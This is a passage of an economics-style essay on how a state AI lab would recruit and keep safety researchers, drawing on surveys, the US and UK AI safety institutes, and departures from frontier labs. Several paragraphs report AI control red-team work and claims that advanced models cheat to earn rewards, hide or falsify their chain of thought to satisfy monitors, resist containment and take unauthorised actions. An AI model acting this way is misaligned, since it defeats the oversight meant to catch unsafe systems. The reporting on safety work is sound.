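OpenAI's staff and customers achieved a little more. After protests and boycotts, chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. A state lab would have no outside customers to boycott it and no separate owner to refuse the Pentagon, so any limits on its work would have to come from the law or from its own staff.

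### From signatures to staffing

At Google in 2018, more than 300 people signed the petition against Project Maven for each one who resigned over it. The resignation rate matters most when a government nationalises an existing company. For a new state lab, the concern is that researchers will refuse to join, and turning down an offer is much easier than leaving a job. The pledge to refuse funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative is a better guide to that case, and most of the faculty in the leading physics departments signed it.

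A researcher's alternatives have changed since then. Anthropic was the only AI lab to reject the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Someone at Google who objects to military use of her models already works for a military supplier, so moving to a state lab might trouble her little more. The state lab would need to offer her much less extra pay to overcome this objection than it would a researcher at Anthropic, a university or a nonprofit.

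Citizenship rules would also exclude some objectors before they could refuse the work. Liguori, an Italian living in London, could not get an ordinary American clearance. Foreigners have another reason to object, because a ban on mass surveillance of Americans doesn't protect them or their families. Turner came to regret asking Google for limits that covered only Americans.

### What AI professionals tell surveys

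Surveys reach people who would neither sign a letter nor resign. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020). Nearly four in ten were positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, about as many were neutral, and just under a quarter were negative. The main attractions were interesting problems and unique resources, and the main deterrent was discomfort with how the department would use the work. Because the sample was small, the share of all such professionals with negative views could easily be six or seven points higher or lower.

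Objections depend heavily on the kind of work. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by James Ryseff and colleagues at RAND, which does much of its research for the American military, found a similar pattern. About a third of respondents at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Yet nearly 90% of all respondents, who included staff at defence contractors, thought military force was justified to defend the United States or its NATO allies against attack.

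All three surveys are dated, since they came before ChatGPT, before Google gave up its pledge and before the dispute with Anthropic. None reports results for safety researchers separately. Safety researchers could object more than their colleagues because more of them worry about what powerful AI might do, or they could object less because more of them already work with governments. A new survey should describe particular jobs to respondents, since someone who would refuse to improve a targeting system might be willing to test whether that system ignores orders.

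### Researchers who want the work

A military mission gives a researcher who values national defence a reason to join. SDI drew 3,000 inquiries, so even a programme that most physicists opposed could attract many applicants. If θ is 0.3 for such a researcher, the state lab is her matched employer and can pay her less than a company would.

Others might join because they think an elected government has a better claim than a company's chief executive to decide how the country uses AI. Altman made a related argument during the dispute, that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended its military work by arguing that companies must work with governments for democratic values to prevail. Turner replied that a company can help democracies without agreeing to every use they ask for.

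Staff can distrust the military without distrusting government in general. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Some of them might well join a state lab set up to provide those tools but refuse to join one that built weapons.

People who want to work on defence may worry about safety as much as anyone, but fear different dangers. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cut the chance of a catastrophic malfunction from 3% to 2%, but raise the chance of a rival country taking the lead from 20% to 25%. A researcher who thinks the rival's lead would be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe would delay, because the extra five points of risk count as half a point, less than the one point the delay removes. A researcher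 who thinks it would be half as bad would release the model. They agree on how likely and how terrible a malfunction would be, and would probably test the model equally carefully. A lab that hired only researchers like the second could therefore test its models well and still rarely delay a release.

Some military arguments are about reliability. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. A researcher who shared that concern would work hard to make models dependable, which is part of safety research, but might be less interested in building a model that refuses an unlawful order.

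A pay premium meant to win over objectors would also attract people who care about neither defence nor safety. It could therefore fill the posts that objectors leave empty without replacing the objectors' concern for safety.

Turner's own argument about safety gives some objectors a reason to join. Labs often look for deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. When a company's model runs on an isolated military network, the company can't read that text, and the military may have nobody trained to read it. A deceptive model would then face little oversight and have access to powerful decision makers. Turner hopes the military will develop this expertise with the government's AI testing centre, which it could do only by hiring people who know how to look for deception.

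## What happens to staff when a government changes the mission

A researcher who joins a state lab to look for deception in AI models may find, after the next election, that a new director wants her to work on something else. Besley and Ghatak suggest that voters in effect choose the principal of a public body. When voters choose a principal with a different mission, staff who were well matched to the old one can soon be mismatched.

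### A new principal

In this example, a researcher values success at 0.3 if she shares the lab's mission and at 0.1 if she doesn't. Success is worth 0.6 to the lab both before and after the election, and her outside option is poor. Her effort after the election depends on whether the lab can change her pay.

| | Bonus | Effort | Lab's expected gain | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.101 |
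| After it, old bonus | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.031 |
| After it, new bonus | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.061 |

A company could raise her bonus at the next pay review, which would limit the fall in her effort to 22%. Civil-service rules make that slow or impossible, so the 44% fall in the row with the old bonus is a better guide for a government employer.

If a rival offers a researcher a job worth 0.32, the lab must already be paying her a bonus of 0.5 to keep her. After the election, the same bonus gives her a gain of 0.18, which is less than the rival's offer, so she resigns. A change of mission therefore leads staff to resign when other jobs are plentiful, and to stay but work less hard when they are scarce.

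Besley and Ghatak suggest that Margaret Thatcher's efforts to change the mission of public bodies in the 1980s lowered staff motivation, but that high unemployment meant public employers had little need to offer better incentives. When jobs became plentiful in the 1990s, those employers began to consider pay schemes like those of private firms. Besley and Ghatak offer this as an illustration and do not test it.

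A new minister who cares about results has some reason to leave the mission alone. If the minister values success under the new mission at 0.6, imposing it on the existing staff with the best bonus brings an expected gain of 0.1225. Keeping the old mission brings more if the minister values success under it at over 0.4. Besley and Ghatak use this reasoning to explain why public bodies resist innovation. Safety researchers therefore have modest protection against small policy changes, but none against a minister who would be happy for the lab's safety team to achieve little.

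The mismatch ends when people who share the new mission replace those who don't. Besley and Ghatak point out that a politicised bureaucracy, whose staff change with the government, might be more efficient than a permanent one. But slow replacement can be worse than none. Suppose that two parties alternate every four years, that bonuses never change, and that a lab replaces a quarter of its staff at the end of each year with people who share the current government's mission. None of the staff share a government's mission in its first year, a quarter do in its second, half in its third and three quarters in its fourth. Average effort is 0.325, compared with 0.35 if the lab never replaced anyone, because its staff would then share the government's mission half the time. A state lab that had to wait eight months for each security clearance might struggle to replace even a quarter of its researchers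 in a year.

### What a researcher expects before the election

A researcher who foresees a change of mission will discount the one she is offered today. Safety research can take years, and she has to do the work before she knows who will use it. Let q be the chance that a new government changes the mission before she finishes. On average, success is then worth

θ = 0.3(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.3 − 0.2q.

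At even odds, θ is 0.2 and her effort is 0.40 instead of 0.45, even though the government she likes is still in office. If she objects to the next government's mission and values success under it at −0.1, even odds reduce θ to 0.1 and her effort to 0.35, which is no more than the effort of someone who never shared the mission.

Recruitment suffers too, but only if staff lose something by leaving. If a researcher could return to her old employer the day after the election and lose nothing, she would need to consider only today's mission. Suppose that going back would leave her 0.2 worse off, because she would have missed several grants of shares and could not show anyone her classified work. The rival's job is worth 0.32 a year, the election is two years away, and there is an even chance that it will change the mission. Staying on after a change would leave her 0.14 a year worse off, so she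 would soon leave. Her expected loss is therefore 0.1. To make up for it over the two years before the election, the state lab has to offer her a job worth 0.37 a year instead of 0.32, which cuts its expected gain from 0.08 to about 0.03. Rules that make it hard to leave a state lab would therefore hurt its recruitment as well.

### Procurement officers and presidents

The best evidence on how political change affects public servants' work comes from US federal procurement officers. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration lists to identify the party affiliation, or lack of one, of almost two million employees. Political appointees, who hold about one in 400 federal jobs, changed with the president. About 80% of them were Democrats under Presidents Clinton and Obama, and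 about 30% under Presidents Bush and Trump. The political make-up of the career civil service hardly changed, so each new president inherits many staff from the other party.

Spenkuch and colleagues studied 15,187 procurement officers and nearly 1.1 million contracts for services and building works, signed between 2004 and 2019. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with the same officer's contracts under a president of the other party. An officer who is bad at the job is bad under both, so differences in ability cannot explain the result. The comparison also accounts for events that affect everyone's contracts in a given month, because when the presidency changes party, some officers gain a president of their own party while others lose one.

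On average, contracts cost 18.6% more than the original price. When the officer in charge and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was about one percentage point larger, an increase of 6% over its usual size. That is roughly $100,000 on a $10 million contract. Nearly all of the effect came from contracts worth at least $25,000, where it was 1.8 points, and for smaller purchases it was too small to distinguish from zero. Longer contracts also finished later when the officer's party differed from the president's. The effect was about as large when Obama succeeded Bush as when Trump succeeded Obama, so it does not seem to depend on one president or party.

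Spenkuch and colleagues tested some explanations other than motivation. They found that misaligned officers did not get more contracts or harder ones, and were no less likely to be promoted for good work. A large government survey suggests that the cause is morale. Groups of staff with more Democrats felt their work was more important under Democratic presidents and were more willing to put in extra effort. This evidence is weaker because the survey is anonymous and the researchers had to estimate people's party from their sex, department and minority status.

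The 6% larger overrun can't be compared directly with the model's 44% fall in effort, because a contract's final cost also depends on the supplier, the weather and luck. Party is also a crude measure of mission. An officer who buys roof repairs does much the same job under any president, and many people who enter the civil service expect to work for governments they didn't vote for. A researcher who gave up a company's salary to work on one particular problem would probably mind much more if her employer dropped it.

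The study leaves out the Defense Department, where the government might well put a state lab, and it stops in 2019. For most of the period it covers, strong job protection kept misaligned officers in their posts. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a job category that would make civil servants in policy roles easier to dismiss. His administration also dismissed thousands of employees who were still on probation. Almost everyone at a new lab would be on probation in its first year.

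### Who leaves after an election

Spenkuch and colleagues found no meaningful rise in departures from the civil service as a whole when the presidency changed hands. The exception was career senior executives, more of whom left in the last months of the Obama administration.

An earlier study, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis's *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (2016), also found that departures were concentrated among senior staff. It estimated that political factors raised turnover in the senior civil service by 30.9% in some agencies during an administration's first three years. The study used the records of 3.5 million employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four presidential transitions, according to NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections*. Most of the civil service was stable, and the people who left were mainly senior career staff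 at agencies whose views diverged from the new president's. Some executives one level down also appeared to stay longer than usual in the hope of filling the vacancies.

If ten in every hundred senior staff leave an agency in an ordinary year, an increase of 30.9% means that about 13 leave. A safety team could lose more, because a private lab would hire a senior safety researcher within weeks, whereas few other employers want the exact experience of a senior housing official. As at other agencies, though, a new government is probably most likely to lose the experienced people who are hardest to replace, while junior staff stay and take their jobs.

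Disagreement also affects who applies. Newly hired career senior executives were 5.7% more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one, and 10.1% more likely to be Republicans under a Republican president. Spenkuch and colleagues suggest that the government may be choosing allies, or that candidates with well-paid alternatives may not apply to an administration they dislike. They also cite a senior diplomat who resigned in 2017 over America's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement but encouraged colleagues to stay and improve things from inside. Safety researchers at private labs have split similarly over whether to leave.

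### The American centre

Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute in November 2023. The institutes' histories are the closest available evidence of how a change in mission affects AI researchers.

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. It recruited Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic.

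In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still test models, focusing on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also be the industry's main contact in government and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. Researchers who tested whether models could help people build weapons could carry on much as before, but those who had come to develop safety standards for companies now worked for a department that saw regulation as an obstacle.

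The centre's leadership became unstable in 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official described his appointment as interim from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks.

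By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which used the president's preferred term for AI. That month the White House was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report directly to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters, citing the news site The Information (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Trump also gave overall charge of AI policy that month to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped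 as White House AI czar*, 2026).

Besley and Ghatak's model has one principal with one mission. In October 2026, a researcher at the centre would have had difficulty identifying her principal, let alone what that person wanted.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, in which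 case a researcher who wants to influence decisions could gain from the move, but one who wants the public to see her results would lose.

The centre has always been small. The September 2025 count of the safety field listed 10 staff there. Its budget also limits how many people it can employ. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, enough for about 40 people at the top of the General Schedule if benefits added 30% to their salaries and the centre bought nothing else. The Associated Press mentioned departures without saying how many, and the best known are those of Kelly and Fall.

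In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on how many top technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The law would make the centre harder to abolish but would do less to protect its mission, since the executive would still choose the director and decide which tests mattered most.

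### The British institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute recruited early from frontier labs, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It can use allowances to pay more than normal civil-service rates. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies that Britain spends around $80 million a year.

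Irving agreed to join AISI in December 2023 and started in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving no longer sees companies as the default place for safety research, but still thinks they are best for some work, such as experiments that require full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the newest models.

According to the essay, Irving at first spent about 80% of the time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. Later, Irving spent 20% on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams. One of those teams studied AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. No company had such safeguards when the work began, so half the team built mock defences and the other half attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind.

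Irving found that the usual friction of government work eased over time. When the institute used its freedom to produce results, officials gave it more freedom. In Washington, by contrast, officials cited coordination problems as a reason for closer supervision.

The British government also changed its institute's mission. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". It would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a serious change for anyone studying discrimination by AI systems, but it made little difference to anyone studying deception or loss of control. A few months later the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Irving writes that the original reasons for joining still hold.

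Labour took power in July 2024, seven months before the institute's name changed, and has since replaced its prime minister. Several of the people involved have outlasted the governments that appointed them. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, is now one of the institute's two directors under Andy Burnham. In September 2026 Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute still publishes research, and lists among its recent work a study of AI persuasion in *Science* and a comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities. At the end of November its directors posted their correspondence with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

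The best-documented departure is that of Irving, who is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and will keep advising the institute. People seldom criticise an organisation they still advise, so Irving's essay is weak evidence that nobody else left unhappy. But it shows that a senior researcher from a frontier lab could work in government for more than two years, through a change of prime minister and a change of mission, and call the job a favourite.

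The institute could still face a more disruptive change if ministers gave it powers to enforce rules. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. An enforcement role might make companies more guarded with its researchers, and some staff who joined to do science would find themselves working for a regulator, though others would welcome the change.

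### Why the two differ

| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Changes of name | 2025 and 2026 | 2025 |
| Yearly budget | Up to $10 million | About $80 million |
| Staff, September 2025 count | 10 | 75 |
| Permanent head, November 2026 | No | Yes |
| Still publishing, November 2026 | No | Yes |

The name changes explain little of what followed. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their bodies within four months of each other, and both moved towards national security, but only the American body later lost its leaders and stopped publishing.

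Legal protection does not explain the difference either, because neither body has had much. The British institute is a directorate of the science department, so a minister could close or redirect it, but governments of both main parties have wanted it to succeed. The American centre went through a change of party in 2025, but it then had three heads in 2026 under the same president. Studies that compare employees' party with the president's would miss these changes in leadership.

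Pay and location more plausibly explain why the American centre was always small than why it had troubles in 2026, since neither changed much while its directors came and went. The highest salary at the British institute is worth roughly as much in dollars as the top of the General Schedule, but a researcher in London gives up less to accept it because private labs there pay less than those in San Francisco. Britain can also hire foreigners more easily, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the institute's location also led it to lose its chief scientist, Irving, when his family needed to be in California.

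The American centre has, if anything, better access to models. Most of the companies whose models both bodies want to test are American, and the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing new systems before release. A researcher who cared only about seeing the newest models early would have had good reason to choose the centre.

Leadership is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. Irving had never before worked with a group where everyone took AI so seriously, and well-known colleagues attract others. But experienced people also avoid employers that may fire them within days. A government that supports its institute will tend to get both good leaders and good staff, so having both doesn't show that the leaders attracted the staff.

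The most likely explanation is steady political support, which gave the British institute eight times the other's funding and let its leaders stay long enough to build something. The comparison cannot prove this because it covers only two institutes, which differ in at least five ways that could matter. About ten governments had joined an international network of such bodies by the end of 2024. A study that followed the staff of all of them through elections and reorganisations would be a much better test.

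### From a testing institute to a state lab

Neither body builds frontier models, so their histories may be a poor guide to how staff would respond at a lab that does. The British institute's few dozen technical staff could leave fairly easily, because their experience testing many companies' models is valuable to each of those companies.

A state lab would also attract much more political attention. Ministers could let the British institute develop in its own way partly because the stakes for them were low. A government that had spent tens of billions of dollars on a lab and thought national security depended on it would be less patient. New presidents replace most political appointees but leave the civil service largely alone. A new president would surely want the director of a state lab to be one of the first people they chose.

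The work staff leave behind would also matter more at a state lab than at a testing institute. If a new government redirects the institute, a researcher's old reports are still true, and companies may still act on them. At a state lab, her work becomes part of the models, so the next government inherits it even if she resigns.

Suppose a researcher's methods will stay in use through two elections, and each election has a 50% chance of bringing in a government that uses them in a way she objects to. The chance that at least one government does so is 75%. If success is worth 0.3 to her when that never happens and −0.1 when it does, its expected value is 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75, which is zero. She would then work for the state lab only for the money, even though she fully supported the government that hired her.

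## How private labs already sort researchers by mission

A researcher who fears that an election will change a state lab's mission can stay at a private lab, but companies change their missions too. Since 2020, safety researchers who lost faith in one company have often moved to another, so a state lab would enter a job market where researchers already sort themselves by mission.

### Who left, why, and where they went

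In the most important move, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI over concerns about safety, according to Fortune (2024), and founded Anthropic in 2021. They had spent two to four years at OpenAI (*Pathways to AGI*, 2026). Workers in Besley and Ghatak's model choose among existing employers, but these researchers found none with the mission they wanted, and investors were willing to fund one. Unhappy senior staff at a state lab could also leave and start their own lab, unless the government had taken up most of the computing power.

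OpenAI lost more safety researchers in 2024. In 2023 it had set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. The team got only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024. Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Next Web), went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

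Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, told Fortune (2024) that colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect". He said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish. He gave up on the company after November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and rehired him within days, and three board members who had focused on AGI safety left. He later started a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 to start or join a policy nonprofit, where he expected more freedom to publish. He left on good terms and still called OpenAI "an exciting place for many kinds of work" (Obsolete's *End of an Era*).

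In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. All seven members moved to other OpenAI teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By August several senior people had left the company, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar (Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Heidecke left as OpenAI was merging its safety and research organisations. The merger may bring safety staff closer to the people who train the models, but it also means that no senior person works only on safety.

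David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October after three and a half years. He blamed a culture of sprinting from one launch to the next and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), but he described his colleagues as smart and hard-working (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). That month OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). If the accusation is true, they were more loyal to the safety field than to their employer, which would also worry a state lab with secrets to protect.

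Anthropic had few public resignations of this kind before 2026. In February, one of its researchers left, partly to write poetry (Axios' *AI+*, 2026). Jacob Coxon resigned in September and left the industry (BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). He had spent three years studying how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not a safety researcher in the strict sense. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and said Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

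### What the retention figures measure

SignalFire and Zeki Data have published figures on how many people move between labs. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that uses its data to help the start-ups it backs hire, and Zeki Data is a British company that specializes in this kind of data. Both firms gain publicity from striking results. Their figures don't separate safety researchers from other staff.

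| Lab | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires for each leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The first column comes from Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025), and the second from Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in the first column is too small to mean much. If SignalFire had followed 200 Anthropic recruits, for example, chance alone could have moved the 80% by five or six points either way. OpenAI's 13-point gap is harder to dismiss, though Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that Anthropic and OpenAI were still too small and too young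 to judge their retention well.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one (Fortune, 2025). People usually cite these ratios as evidence that Anthropic's mission attracts staff. But SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) acknowledges that some of this movement is to be expected when a fashionable start-up hires from a larger, older company.

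Zeki's ratio of hires to departures reflects growth as well as loyalty. Suppose two labs each start with 1,000 staff and lose 200. A lab that doubles in size has to hire 1,200 people, or six for each leaver, while one that stays the same size hires one for each leaver, though its staff are just as loyal. Since 2022, Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. If both labs grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic still retained staff much better, losing about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, compared with about 21 at OpenAI.

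The only figure for safety staff alone is Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. Across the whole company, 67% of staff were still there after two years, a much slower rate of loss. Kokotajlo had left in protest and his count was rough, but even if it was off by several people, safety researchers were leaving OpenAI faster than its other staff.

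Mission and money are hard to separate in Google DeepMind's staff departures. In the second quarter of 2023, the lab hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. The ratio fell to about 2 as the lab restricted publication and moved from open-ended science to improving its Gemini models. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products". But current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers and the shares that OpenAI and Anthropic could give before going public. Of the people who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Concern about safety probably didn't drive most of these moves, since Meta attracted almost as many people as Anthropic.

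### What holds researchers in place

Safety researchers at a frontier lab can study models that nobody outside has seen. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). A researcher who leaves for a nonprofit can test such a model only if the company invites her to. A state lab could match this attraction if its own models were as good, or if the law gave it access to the companies' models.

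Computing power is easier for a government to provide because it mainly takes money, and it matters a great deal to researchers. In January 2026, several founding staff of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher attributed this mostly to "insane packages", but Fortune (2026) adds that new labs lack the large computing clusters of established ones. However, the experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a lab can have plenty of computing power and still give its safety researchers little of it. A state lab could make a more credible promise than the one OpenAI broke by reserving a fixed share for safety work and letting outsiders audit it.

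Shares also give researchers a reason to stay. A lab typically grants stock in instalments over several years, so a researcher who leaves halfway through loses the rest. A state lab has no shares to give, though it could offer bonuses paid after three or four years. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may have weakened this incentive, since its staff can gradually sell the shares they already own. On the day trading began, Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, but it is too early to answer it.

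Money does not explain all of Anthropic's retention. When Meta made enormous offers to researchers in 2025, Amodei refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta had not approached. He says that staff stayed anyway (OODA Loop). In the model, an employer whose mission matches its staff's should be able to keep them without matching outside offers. But an employer can also do this when its staff expect their shares to be worth far more in a year, and Amodei had an incentive to credit the mission.

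Many researchers also believe that safety work matters most inside the leading lab. Coxon described Anthropic's version of this belief: no rival would act as responsibly, so Anthropic had better get there first. *Pathways to AGI* makes a related argument for staying at a lab one distrusts. It argues that safety-minded people tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return, and that discoveries made elsewhere will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. Sorting can therefore make each researcher happier but leave the least careful lab with the fewest people to restrain it. The belief that safety work matters most at the leading lab would help a state lab recruit only if it led the field or had some power over the labs that did.

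### Whether the companies are good matches

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their chain of thought, or write a false one to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

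OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The report does not show what share of staff have these doubts. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, some of whom may not have been employees, and Anthropic alone has 5,300 staff. People who are content with their employer also have less reason to talk to a journalist. But two safety leaders at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, had said similar things under their own names in September. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which suggests the doubts are not limited to a few junior staff.

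A researcher who doubts a model's safety may still be well matched with her employer, since labs hire safety researchers to find such problems. She may be delighted with her job if her warning delays a release. She would be mismatched if the lab ignored her, and the evidence on whether labs do this is mixed. Both companies paused some training in 2026 to investigate models that had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, yet on 28 August it began training a much more powerful model.

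Anthropic has also changed its stated mission, removing a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks (The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the prospectus for its share sale played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Besley and Ghatak suggest that trustees can make a mission credible, and Anthropic has such trustees in its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It therefore protects the mission from outside shareholders, but not if the people who own the most stock change their minds. However, the seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, as Fore reported, so personal wealth is probably a weaker motive for them than for most executives.

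Many worried people stay because sorting matches each worker with the best employer available, which may still be a poor one. The researcher in the earlier example has an ideal mission of 0.2 on the line from 0 (safety) to 1 (winning the race). If Anthropic stood at 0.4 and OpenAI at 0.6, success would be worth 0.28 to her at Anthropic and 0.22 at OpenAI. If Anthropic then moved to 0.5, success there would be worth 0.255 to her, still more than at OpenAI. She would be less satisfied and work less hard for the same bonus, but she would have no reason to move to OpenAI.

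A state lab at 0.3 would be worth 0.295 to her, more than either company. The positions are invented, but they show why a better employer might attract researchers even when few are resigning. The better mission would make up for only a small difference in bonus. Its advantage over Anthropic is 0.04 per success, so she would move only if the state lab's bonus was at most 0.04 lower. A state lab at 0.8, built to win a race, would be worth 0.12 to her, less than either company.

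### Where doubt takes people

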